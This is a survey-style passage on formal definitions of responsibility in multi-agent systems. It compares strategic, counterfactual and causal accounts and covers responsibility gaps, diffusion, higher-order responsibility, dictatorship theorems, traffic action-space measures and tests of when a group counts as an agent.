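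These cases support Beckers's decision to leave intention out of responsibility and consider it when assigning praise or blame. His definition is also easier to apply to current AI systems, whose intentions are hard to establish. But a machine that used only his definition to choose its actions would have no reason to treat the loop case differently from the original trolley case.

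## Having been able to prevent the outcome

Ramírez Abarca's formulas all require that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome. A family of definitions from game theory and logic makes this kind of ability the main test of responsibility. Most of them depend only on whether the agent could have prevented what happened, not on its intentions or causal contribution.

"Could have prevented it" can mean different things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, what people can do depends on which facts we hold fixed, and there is no consensus on which facts those are. In a game, for example, we have to decide whether to hold fixed what the other players did.

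### Two readings of "could have done otherwise"

Let σ be the strategy profile that the agents actually followed. It consists of agent i's own strategy, σᵢ, and everyone else's, σ₋ᵢ. Agent i has:

- *active responsibility* if σᵢ leads to the outcome whatever the others do, and some other profile avoids it;
- *passive responsibility* if the outcome happened, and i had another strategy that would have avoided it while the others kept to σ₋ᵢ;
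- *counterfactual responsibility* if the outcome happened, and i had a strategy that would have avoided it whatever the others did.

The first two definitions follow *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023). Active responsibility requires that some other profile avoids the outcome, so nobody is actively responsible for an inevitable outcome.

Anyone who is counterfactually responsible is also passively responsible, because a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the others do also prevents it given what they actually did. The reverse is not true, and active responsibility can occur without either of the others. The snipers and an example from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* together illustrate this. In that example, a President authorises a nuclear strike and two officers turn their keys, and any one of the three could have stopped the launch.

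| Case and agent | Active | Passive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both snipers fire: either sniper | Yes | No | No |
| Only the first sniper fires: first sniper | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only the first sniper fires: second sniper | No | No | No |
| Nuclear strike: the President or either officer | No | Yes | Yes |

When an outcome has more causes than it needs, there may be no agent who is actively or passively responsible for it. In the election that a candidate won by 17 votes to 2, no single vote guaranteed the result or could have changed it. For such cases, *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* adds a more general notion of contribution, based on Braham and van Hees's account.

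According to Mohsen and Naumov, "could have done otherwise" has meant, in the literature, having a strategy that works whatever the other agents do. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) also uses this reading, but contrasts it with work by Chunyan Mu, Muhammad Najib and Nir Oren that holds the other agents' actions fixed. Requiring such a strategy can be very lenient, since it excuses a sniper who fires alone because his colleague might have fired instead.

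*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) emphasises that the order of moves also matters. Suppose the second sniper sees the first hold fire, and then shoots. At that moment he could have guaranteed the victim's survival, so he is counterfactually responsible. He would not be if both snipers had chosen simultaneously.

Who is responsible also depends on how the outcome is described. In an example from Mohsen and Naumov, three factories dump a pollutant into lakes, and the fish in Lake B die. One factory could have guaranteed the survival of the fish in Lake B by dumping into Lake A, and another could have done so by dumping into Lake C, so both are responsible for those deaths. But if the harmful outcome is that fish die in any lake, none of the three factories is responsible.

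### Minimal responsible groups

When no individual could have guaranteed prevention, a group might have been able to. Gladyshev and colleagues summarise the usual definition in three clauses. A group G is responsible for an outcome φ if:

1. φ happened;
2. G had a strategy to prevent φ;
3. no smaller part of G had such a strategy.

The strategy in clause 2 has to work whatever the agents outside G do. Clause 3 excludes agents who add nothing to the group's power. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018) uses only the first two clauses, so if two agents could have prevented a fire, a group made up of those two and any other agent is also to blame for it.

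If both snipers fire, the only responsible group is the pair. The same is true if only the first sniper fires, since he couldn't have guaranteed the victim's survival by himself. The second sniper therefore belongs to a group responsible for the death even though he didn't fire.

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) gives a more complicated example. Four leaders visit a king. North has a pill with 1 gram of poison and East has one with 3 grams. West has 3 grams of antidote and South has 5. One gram of antidote neutralises one gram of poison, but an excess of 4 grams of either is fatal. North and East get access to the king's wine first, then West and South, and nobody sees what the others do. All four drop in their pills. The wine now contains 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, and the 4 excess grams of antidote kill the king.

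No leader could have guaranteed the king's survival alone, but four minimal groups could have:

| Group | Safe strategy | Largest excess the others could cause |
|---|---|---|
| West and South | Only West drops his pill | 3 grams of antidote |
| North and South | Neither drops his pill | 3 grams of poison or antidote |
| East and South | Neither drops his pill | 3 grams of antidote |
| North, East and West | Only East drops his pill | 3 grams of poison |

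North and West are not a responsible group because, if they had both kept their pills, the king would have survived only if East dropped his. If East had kept his too, South's 5 grams would have been fatal.

It is odd that North and East both belong to responsible groups, because the king died of too much antidote and their poison only made the overdose smaller. Passive responsibility fits the cause of death better. Given what the others did, West could have saved the king by keeping his pill, which would have left an excess of 1 gram of antidote. South could have saved him the same way, leaving an excess of 1 gram of poison, but North and East could not have saved him. However, West and South didn't know what was in the wine, so saving the king this way would have been luck for either of them.

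### Knowing which strategy works

Gladyshev and colleagues argue that a group is responsible for an outcome only if it knew which strategy would have prevented it. Their example is someone who knows that some password opens a safe but doesn't know which one. Suppose a patient dies because the antidote was locked in a safe, and an agent who didn't know the four-digit code had only one attempt at it. One of the 10,000 possible codes would have saved the patient, but it would be unreasonable to hold the agent responsible for not entering it.

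In symbols, Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and [δ]φ means that φ is true after every execution of the action δ. The two kinds of knowledge differ only in the order of the symbols:

- K∃δ[δ]¬φ: the agent knows that some action prevents φ;
- ∃δK[δ]¬φ: there is some action that the agent knows prevents φ.

Only the second makes an agent responsible. For groups, Gladyshev and colleagues replace K with E_G, "everyone in G knows", and add Y, "on the previous step". The full definition is:

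Resp_G(φ) = φ ∧ Y∃δ_G E_G[δ_G]¬φ ∧ ¬∃H⊂G Y∃δ_H E_H[δ_H]¬φ

The three parts correspond to the three clauses, with the knowledge requirement added to the second and third.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues instead require a *uniform* strategy, under which an agent does the same thing in any two situations it can't tell apart, so West can't base his choice on what North and East secretly did. But this doesn't fully solve the problem of the safe, because under their formal definition a strategy only has to work from the situation the agents were actually in. "Always enter 4711" is a uniform strategy, and it would have saved the patient if 4711 happened to be the code. The agent would then be responsible for failing to make a lucky guess. Gladyshev and colleagues' formula avoids this because the action has to work in every situation the agent considers possible.

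A definition for groups must also specify whose knowledge counts. Two guards who each know a different half of the code are not responsible under "everyone knows" for leaving the safe shut, even if they were standing next to each other, because neither knows the whole code. Gladyshev and colleagues considered using the members' combined knowledge, which would include the whole code, but thought it too weak a basis for blame. They also rejected common knowledge, where everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, as too demanding.

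A knowledge requirement can also excuse people who should have known better, such as the doctor who did not read the drug's warnings. Gladyshev and colleagues' logic can deal with him by going back two steps:

YY∃δ_G E_G[δ_G]∃δ′_G E_G[δ′_G]¬φ

Two steps ago, the doctor could have read the warnings, and he knew he would learn from them how to prescribe safely. Similarly, the guards could have told each other their halves of the code. However, the formula has to specify the number of steps, and the logic cannot express "at some point in the past".

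### Responsibility for a risk

All these definitions require that the outcome happened. The law sometimes punishes people for creating a danger even if nobody gets hurt, for example by driving recklessly or leaving a gun where a child can reach it. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore treat a high risk as a harmful outcome in itself.

In Gladyshev and colleagues' first example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. A health care agent can choose treatment A, B or C, which reduce the risk to 55%, 30% and 10%. No treatment is certain to save the patient, so under the standard definition the agent is never responsible for the death, even if it chooses A. Gladyshev and colleagues think it reasonable to blame the agent for choosing A or B, because C was safer. Under their definition, an agent that chooses A or B is responsible for *not minimising* the risk, whether or not the patient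 dies.

Their second example is a self-driving car on a highway, with a .001% risk of an accident. Keeping its speed leaves the risk unchanged, speeding up raises it to .005%, and stopping in a parking lot reduces it to 0. If the car had to minimise the risk, it would be irresponsible to do anything except stop. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore also define responsibility for *increasing* a risk, which applies only if the risk is higher than before the agent acted and the agent could have avoided raising it. In this example, the car meets both conditions only if it speeds up.

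An earlier definition, which they published in 2023, uses a fixed threshold. A group is responsible if the risk exceeds the threshold and the group could have kept it at or below that level. The table uses thresholds of 20% for the patient and .001% for the car:

| Choice | Risk | Standard definition | Exceeding the threshold | Not minimising | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
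| Treatment B | 30% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment C | 10% | No | No | No | No |
| Keep speed | .001% | Only after an accident | No | Yes | No |
| Speed up | .005% | Only after an accident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop | 0 | No | No | No | No |

Neither of the new definitions works for both examples. The health care agent's job is to reduce an existing risk, but under the second definition it could choose A, the worst treatment, without being responsible, because even A is better than nothing. The car's initial risk is a normal part of driving, but under the first definition the car could not drive at all. A threshold can give the right answer in both cases, but only if someone sets it separately for each. A threshold can also be too strict. If it were 5% for the patient, the agent would not be responsible even for choosing A, because no treatment could have met the threshold.

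Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different situations need different definitions, and regard the logic itself as their main contribution. They also suggest allowing a margin above the minimum, which could excuse the car for keeping its speed but not for speeding up.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is another way to treat the two cases alike. If we ignore costs, it is 0.45 for treatment A and 0.2 for B, but only 0.00001 for keeping the car's speed and 0.00005 for speeding up. Including the cost of abandoning a journey would reduce the car's figures further. But the degree doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so a car that must obey a rule still needs a cutoff.

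### Preventing an outcome and causing it

*Causality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kerkhove, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that still needs an attentive driver and crashes into a tree felled by a storm. The storm may be a cause of the crash, but it has no strategies, so a test based on strategies can only apply to the driver and the car.

In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) turn a causal model into a game in which each agent chooses the value of its own variable, and agents whose variables depend on those of other agents move after them. They prove the theorem from Dastani's lecture, which equates being a but-for cause of an outcome with having been able to avoid it, provided that the other agents act as the causal model prescribes.

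When agents move in turn, the proviso "given what the others did" can mean holding either their rules or their actions fixed. In Kerkhove and colleagues' main example, a car has a distracted driver, an obstacle detector, and a driving assistant that brakes when the detector sends a signal. An obstacle appears, the detector signals, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The signal is a but-for cause of avoiding the collision if we hold the assistant's *rule* fixed, because without the signal the assistant would have kept driving. If we held its *action* fixed instead, it would brake even without the signal, so the signal would make no difference.

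The theorem is less useful for HP causes that are not but-for causes. In late preemption, the first sniper can save the victim by holding fire, but only in a game where the second bullet is certain to miss. Building that game requires already knowing that the miss is the fact to hold fixed. Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot, in general, find such causes.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues give an example in which the causal and strategic tests give different results. A traveller is about to cross a desert. One enemy poisons the water in his canteen, then another empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. The causal test holds only the enemy who emptied the canteen responsible. Under the strategic test, the minimal responsible group contains both enemies, because neither could have saved the traveller alone. They reach a similar conclusion about two people who throw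 rocks at a bottle, which the first rock to arrive shatters. The thrower whose rock arrives too late, like the second sniper in late preemption, causes nothing but belongs to the responsible group.

Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, uses an attempted murder to show that neither causal nor passive responsibility implies the other. Two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink, and a waiter serves it to the victim. If the waiter had not served it, one of the killers would have done so on the next turn. A guard could have intervened at any time before or while the drink was served, but did nothing. In Karimian's analysis, the killers are both causally and passively responsible, the waiter only causally, and the guard only passively.

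Both differences depend on choices in the definitions. The guard is not a cause because Karimian does not count doing nothing as one. Under the but-for test, the guard's inaction would be a cause. The waiter is not passively responsible because Karimian holds the killers' strategies fixed, including the plan to serve the drink if necessary. If we held their actions fixed instead, nobody else would have served it:

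| Agents | Causal responsibility | Passive, others' strategies fixed | Passive, others' actions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guard | No | Yes | Yes |

An investigator who knew only what happened could not tell which of the last two columns applies to the waiter, because the events do not reveal whether there was a backup plan. Karimian describes the waiter as an innocent bystander, and the strategic test also clears the waiter, but for the wrong reason. Without the backup plan, the waiter could have prevented the attempt and would count as passively responsible, though the waiter would be just as innocent. The waiter is excused by not knowing about the poison, which falls under the epistemic condition.

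### Frankfurt's objection

Strategic definitions are based on the principle of alternate possibilities. Like other computer scientists, Karimian associates this principle with Frankfurt, although Frankfurt rejected it. If Frankfurt was right, an agent can be responsible for something it had no power to prevent.

Frankfurt starts with threats. A man who obeys a threat purely out of terror is not responsible for what he does. But suppose Jones had already decided to do the same thing for his own reasons, and acts on that decision and not because of the threat. Frankfurt thinks Jones is fully responsible, even though he would have given in to the threat anyway. Someone might object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt replaces it with Black, who would use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain if that were necessary to make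 him act. Frankfurt argues that Black's presence can't excuse Jones when Jones acts on his own, because Black then plays no part in what he does.

In the version where Jones poisons Smith, which Beckers also discusses, Jones had no strategy that would have saved Smith from both Black and Jones himself, so he is not counterfactually responsible. If we hold Black's plan fixed, Jones is not passively responsible either. If Black counts as a player, the only minimal responsible group consists of Jones and Black, although Black did nothing. Active responsibility gives a better answer. Jones is actively responsible because his poison guaranteed Smith's death and Smith would have lived if both men had left him alone.

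Yazdanpanah and colleagues say their definition handles Frankfurt's scenario, but they discuss a different case, in which a person shoots someone under the influence of medication and is not responsible because he couldn't have done otherwise. Frankfurt would agree that he isn't responsible, since the medication explains the shooting. Frankfurt's objection concerns cases where whatever removes the alternatives plays no part in what happens. Braham and van Hees also claim to handle such cases, but Beckers says they are mistaken. In their equation, Smith dies if Jones poisons him or Black adopts his preferred strategy. This has the same form as the equation for simultaneous shots, so it cannot distinguish a man who waits in reserve from a second killer.

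Frankfurt's argument was important because it challenged an assumption shared by people who thought determinism compatible with responsibility and people who thought it incompatible. As *Responsibility and Control* explains, both sides usually agreed that responsibility requires control, and argued about whether determinism removes it. The same question arises for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Strategic definitions avoid it by treating every action in the game as available, even if the program would never have chosen it.

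One of several defences of the principle is what *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and Jones could have given that sign, so he had an alternative. But the sign might be an involuntary twitch, as in Frankfurt's illustration, and a twitch is a poor basis for responsibility. Giving the sign also would not have saved Smith. The defence works better if Jones is responsible for killing Smith *on his own initiative*, which he could have avoided.

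Carl Ginet replies that Jones's responsibility depends on whether Jones could have prevented the sign. Loutensock objects in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases* that Ginet assumes what he needs to prove, namely that responsibility requires an alternative.

*Defending the principle of alternate possibilities* (Copp, 1997) defends the principle only as a principle about blame, using the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Roughly, if Jones is to blame for what he did, he ought to have done something else, and so he must have been able to. This defense helps strategic definitions meant to assign blame, but not definitions like Beckers's, which separate responsibility from blame.

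Strategic definitions can also answer Frankfurt by holding Black's actions fixed instead of his plan. Black did nothing, so if Jones had not poisoned Smith, Smith would have lived, and Jones is passively responsible. But this approach gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose the obstacle detector fails to send its signal, the driving assistant keeps going, and the car crashes. If we hold the assistant's action fixed, a signal would have changed nothing, so the faulty detector counts as not responsible. Under HP, both Jones's poisoning and the missing signal are causes, because we can hold Black's inaction fixed in the first case and let the assistant respond in the second. A strategic definition that applies the same rule to every case will get one of these two wrong.

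## When a group causes harm and no member is responsible

If two snipers fire at the same moment, neither could have guaranteed the victim's survival, so under counterfactual responsibility nobody is responsible for a death that two people deliberately caused. This is a *responsibility gap*, in which a group brings about a bad outcome but no single member is responsible for it. (Philosophers also use the term for harm done by a learning machine that no human controls, which is a separate problem.) The opposite is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which two or more agents are each responsible for the same outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) associates diffusion with a "circle of blame", in which each party blames the others, and with the bystander effect, in which witnesses to an emergency each leave it to someone else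 to intervene.

Whether a case is a gap depends on the definition of responsibility. Both snipers can be responsible under Beckers's definition, which makes the same shooting a case of diffusion. Most formal work on gaps, however, uses a counterfactual definition.

### Two factories on a river

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) adapts an example of Halpern's to show how gaps and diffusion arise. Factories A and B stand on a river, and 15 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish. Each factory dumps either its whole stock or nothing.

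Suppose each factory has 10 kilograms to dump. The fish die only if both dump, so either factory can guarantee that the fish survive by not dumping. If both dump, both are responsible, and the but-for test gives the same result.

Now suppose each has 20 kilograms, so that either factory can kill the fish alone. If they choose simultaneously, neither can guarantee that the fish live, and every possible way of killing them falls into the gap. If A chooses first and B sees what A did, the gap shrinks but doesn't close:

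| Who dumps | Responsible, if they choose at once | Responsible, if A chooses first | But-for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | Nobody | Nobody | A |
| Only B | Nobody | B | B |
| Both | Nobody | Nobody | Neither |

The result in the first row is the hardest to accept. Factory A poisoned the river by itself, but it has the same excuse as the sniper who fired alone, that the other might have acted. The but-for test here holds the other factory's action fixed, so it rules out this excuse and leaves a gap only when both factories dump. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, the excuse counts only in proportion to how likely A thought B was to dump.

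Making agents act in turn helps because later agents know more and so have more opportunities to guarantee a good result. Jiang and Naumov point out that give-way signs and the "priority to the right" rule make drivers take turns. But acting in turn can also create diffusion. In an example from their article on gaps and diffusion, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that will disqualify them unless a woman and a man on the team wear the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they all dress without consulting each other, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a gap. If Ann dresses first, then Bob, then Charles, either man could have matched her, so both are responsible for a disqualification. If the men dress first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible.

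Even when exactly one agent counts as responsible, it may be the wrong one. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that could not stop in time hit his car from behind. Jiang and Naumov model this as a choice for each driver between braking and continuing. The uncle could have guaranteed that no collision happened by driving on, and the lorry driver had no such option, so only the uncle is responsible, even though he was trying to obey the law. The model gives this result because it begins at the yellow light. If it began earlier, when the lorry driver chose how closely to follow, he too would have had a way to prevent the collision.

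### Responsibility for the gap

One way to close a gap is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest group that could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen. In the river case with 20 kilograms each and simultaneous choices, that group is the pair of factories. This method always identifies a responsible group if the harm was avoidable, because some group could then have avoided it. Jiang and Naumov object that it also brings back diffusion. It can also include a factory that dumped nothing, just as it included the sniper who held fire.

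Another way is to look for someone who is responsible for the gap itself. Suppose nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to no one, there is a gap, and the chair is responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov call this *second-order responsibility*. If the chair was ill and nobody had appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap, and one can ask who is responsible for that gap.

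For a formal definition, let agents 1 to n act once each, in that order, and let vᵢ stand for agent i's action. Let γ be the condition that they should jointly satisfy, such as "nobody dumps". Then for every order d from 1 upwards:

- G₀ = ¬γ (the agents violated the condition);
- Rᵢᵈ = G_{d−1} ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ ¬G_{d−1} (agent i is responsible at order d);
- G_d = G_{d−1} ∧ ¬R₁ᵈ ∧ … ∧ ¬Rₙᵈ (nobody is responsible at any order up to d).

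The middle line means that the outcome lies in the previous gap and that, given what the earlier agents actually did, agent i had an action that would have kept the outcome out of that gap whatever the later agents did. When d is 1, this is ordinary counterfactual responsibility.

Suppose a third factory, C, joins the other two, each has 20 kilograms, and they choose in the order A, B, C.

| What happened | Who is responsible | Order |
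|---|---|---|
| Only C dumped | C | First |
| A held back, B dumped | B | Second |
| A dumped | A | Third |

In the middle row, B could not have guaranteed that the fish lived, because C might still have dumped. But if B had not dumped, C would have been responsible for any deaths, so B could have guaranteed that there was no gap. A could not have guaranteed that there was no gap, because B might have dumped next. A could only have kept the outcome out of the second-order gap. In every row, the responsible factory is the first one that dumped.

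Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once, in turn, there is never a gap at order n, as long as the agents could have satisfied the condition. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* had already shown that gaps disappear at a high enough order, even when the same agent can act several times. Its bound on that order is one less than the number of possible endings. For three factories with two options each, the earlier result rules out a gap at order 7, while Jiang and Naumov's rules one out at order 3.

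The order of play is essential. When two factories with 20 kilograms each choose simultaneously, every harmful outcome is in the gap. Neither factory can keep the outcome out of the gap by holding back, because the other might dump, so neither is second-order responsible. The second-order gap is therefore the same as the first-order gap, and so is every higher-order gap. For the same reason, higher-order responsibility does not narrow the gap for the two snipers who fire together.

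*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* also contains the real case of Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana. The governor could grant clemency only if a state board recommended it. In December 2014 a legislator introduced a bill to let the governor decide alone. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused to recommend clemency, nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The board could not have guaranteed his release, because the governor might have refused, and the governor would never have had a choice to make. But both the legislature and the board could have avoided the gap by passing the decision to the governor, so both would have been second-order responsible, which shows that higher-order responsibility can be diffuse too. The state's House of Representatives actually approved the bill, and the governor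 freed Beach.

It is also strange to fault a factory that killed every fish in the river for leaving nobody responsible, rather than for killing them. A more direct solution, from the same paper, is to add another kind of responsibility. An agent is responsible for *seeing to* an outcome if it could guarantee that outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of avoiding it. If A goes first and dumps, it sees to the death of the fish. Together, this definition and counterfactual responsibility leave no gaps in any game where two agents take turns. They do leave a gap in the Montana case, because the legislature might have bypassed the board, so the board could not guarantee from the start that Beach would stay in prison.

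Checking for gaps can take a great deal of computation. A program can do it quickly if it has the whole game written out as a tree, but the tree for 30 agents with two options each has more than a billion endings. Jiang and Naumov therefore describe a game with a logical formula, which can be much shorter. They prove that, for games described this way, deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes the gap is Π_{2d+1}-complete, which means it is as hard as any question of the form "for every x₁, is there an x₂ such that for every x₃ …?" with 2d + 1 alternating parts. Ordinary responsibility requires three parts, and every further order adds two. Computer scientists know of no efficient method even for the simplest of these problems. Jiang and Naumov also show that checking for diffusion takes only two alternating parts, and that checking for gaps and diffusion together is no harder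 than checking for diffusion alone.

### Why avoiding diffusion requires a dictator

These proposals add new kinds of responsibility. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2022) instead starts from axioms that any definition of responsibility should satisfy. It is one of only a few studies to define the gap formally, according to *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*. Two natural candidates for such axioms are that there should be no gaps and no diffusion. Under the counterfactual definition, however, whether these axioms hold depends on how the group makes its decisions, and *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that very few procedures avoid diffusion.

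They call an agent a *dictator* at some point in a procedure if, from then on, it can guarantee any of the possible decisions whatever the others do. In an *elected dictatorship*, every way the procedure can unfold passes through a point at which someone is a dictator. Their theorems are:

1. a procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship;
2. if there are only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

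Their examples come from American history:

| Procedure | Dictator at the start | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of Confederation: Congress decides alone | Congress | No |
| US Constitution: the President can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto | Congress | Yes |
| Thirteen colonies: others can veto what the assembly passes | None | Yes |
| Invented procedure with an assembly, a governor and a king | None | No |

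Under the Constitution, Congress can block a bill by rejecting it or enact one by overriding a veto, so it is a dictator. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for its failure, because either could have made it law. A dictator is therefore necessary but not sufficient for avoiding diffusion. In the invented procedure, the assembly sends a bill to the governor or the king, and the governor can return it to the assembly or pass it to the king. Whoever receives it last decides alone, and nobody could have guaranteed the result before then.

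The first theorem holds because early and late power can make two agents responsible for the same decision. This happens when one agent could have ruled out the decision early on but did not, and another later makes that decision despite being able to choose differently. To avoid this, the procedure must not let any agent rule anything out before the final choice, so the last agent must have every option open. With two agents, the procedure becomes a race to be the first dictator. In a finite race of this kind, one player always has a winning strategy and is therefore a dictator from the start.

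Naumov and Tao assume that agents act in turn, that they know all the earlier moves, and that chance plays no part. The theorem fails if the agents do not act in turn. For example, a majority vote by secret ballot has no dictator and no diffusion, but with three or more voters it avoids diffusion only because no voter can guarantee an outcome, so nobody is ever responsible.

The theorem also covers responsibility for good outcomes. When A and B each have 20 kilograms and A chooses first, the two factories are never both responsible for the fish dying. But if neither dumps, both are responsible for the fish surviving, since either could have killed them. A regulator who cares only about harm could ignore this kind of diffusion. Jiang and Naumov, who consider only harm, say that many non-trivial procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion.

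When two agents act once each, in turn, requiring exactly one responsible agent for every harm gives one of them complete control over whether harm occurs. If the first agent can make harm impossible, it is responsible for any harm that occurs. The second must then never be able to prevent harm, so the first agent's choice alone determines whether harm occurs. If the first agent can't make harm impossible, it is never responsible. The second must then always be able to prevent harm, so the second agent's choice alone determines whether it occurs.

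*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* proves the matching result for gaps, that a yes-or-no procedure has none exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, provided everyone knows the earlier moves. This result also covers agents who act simultaneously. For example, a dean can approve a proposal, reject it, or refer it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. If the committee decides, the dean is responsible and no committee member is, because the dean could have guaranteed the opposite decision. For yes-or-no decisions made in turn, the two results together imply that a procedure without diffusion has no gaps either.

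The result about gaps fails with three options, because an agent may be able to block any one of them without being able to impose any. It also weakens when agents lack information. If responsibility requires knowing how to prevent the outcome, having no gaps is no longer equivalent to being an elected dictatorship.

Diffusion of responsibility is probably not bad enough to justify giving one agent this much power. When two factories each dump 10 kilograms, the verdict that both are responsible is clear and seems correct. A circle of blame arises when each party can persuade others that the fault lies elsewhere. Neither factory has grounds for that under the counterfactual definition, because each is fully responsible regardless of what the other could have done.

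### How road users restrict one another

Unlike the factories, which have two options each, a pedestrian or a car has many. Researchers at Delft University of Technology measure responsibility in traffic by counting how many safe options one road user takes away from another, a measure they call *feasible action-space reduction* (FeAR). *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path, forcing her to slow down. The robot is causally responsible for her path to the extent that it reduced her options.

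In the simplest version, road users move on a grid. Let n be the number of moves that would not lead the affected person into a collision, given what everyone else actually does. Let n* be the number she would have had if the other road user had instead made the move normally expected of it. Then:

FeAR = (n* − n) / n*

If a pedestrian would have had 10 safe moves but the robot's turn leaves her 6, the robot's score is 0.4. A score of 1 means the robot left her no safe move. A negative score means it gave her more room than expected, which the researchers call being "courteous". In the continuous version, an action is an acceleration in some direction, and the measure compares areas of safe accelerations instead of counting moves.

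The score depends on which move people expect. If they expect a car to keep its speed and direction, a car that does so scores 0 by definition, no matter how little room it leaves others. If they expect it to stand still, the same car can have a high score. George and colleagues suggest basing the expected move on traffic rules or on models of how people usually move, so the measure depends on how good those rules or models are.

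The original measure has the same weakness as the but-for test. Suppose a third person has 8 safe moves, and a robot and a pedestrian both block the same two. If either had stood still, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each has a score of 0. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the moves of a whole group at once. If both had stood still, the third person would have had 8 safe moves instead of 6, so the pair's score is 2/8, or 0.25.

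Their program first looks for single agents that restrict the affected person, then pairs, then larger groups. It then removes the obstacles it has found, looks for agents whose moves matter only after that removal, and puts these in a lower tier. In a scene with one robot and seven pedestrians, the robot restricts three of the pedestrians by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure. The researchers also simulated eight agents at a crossing, with 250 cases for each of three styles of movement. Considering groups revealed the most additional influence when agents crossed aggressively, and generally less when the affected agent was farther from the others.

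These scores measure a person's options, not whether a collision happened, and they leave out knowledge and intention. George and colleagues suggest using them to search large collections of traffic data for cases that deserve closer study. That limit seems sensible, because a group score can show that several road users boxed someone in together even if they never noticed one another.

### When a group is an agent

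All the definitions so far treat some groups as single agents, but none includes a test of whether they are. Naumov and Tao's Congress consists of hundreds of people who vote, while the two factories may have no contact. The factories "could have prevented" the deaths only in the sense that some combination of their actions would have done so, and nobody was in a position to choose that combination.

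*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on behaviour. A group counts as an agent if we can correctly predict what it does by treating it as a single agent that rationally pursues one goal. The test uses a detailed causal model of the members and a simpler one in which the group is a single decision-maker. If someone intervenes to change the members' circumstances or preferences, the simpler model must have a corresponding change that predicts the same result as the detailed one.

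Anything counts as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues also require the group to behave differently in at least some circumstances. They prove that members who follow fixed policies regardless of how everything else works can't form an agent in this sense if the simple model preserves all the information available to the group.

Their main experiment simulates five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new level of pollution by treating the country as one agent. They compared the errors with those from assuming that nothing would change:

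| Voting rule | Reduction in error from treating countries as agents |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others | 95.0% |
| Median of the votes | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

Whether a population behaves like an agent therefore depends on its rules as well as its members, and can be a matter of degree.

Jørgensen and colleagues are concerned with predicting groups, but their test also matters for responsibility. If one company owns and directs both factories, we can treat it as a single player that could have guaranteed the fish lived by dumping nothing, so it is responsible and there is no gap. If the factories are independent, calling the pair responsible doesn't identify anyone who made the wrong choice, though it may still be a good reason to require them to coordinate in future.

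To be responsible under Beckers's definition, a group that passes the test must also have something that serves as its beliefs. A group can behave predictably even if its members never combine what they know. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a standard closer to what this definition requires. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise it, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, has states that motivate it, and can process both, even if its members don't share beliefs or desires. Two guards who each know half of a safe's code would meet this standard only if they had some way of combining what they know.

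A group may also fail the test while one of its members is clearly responsible. If a country picks a citizen at random and that citizen then sets its pollution level, treating the country as an agent gives poor predictions. But the citizen could have chosen any level and is responsible for the result.

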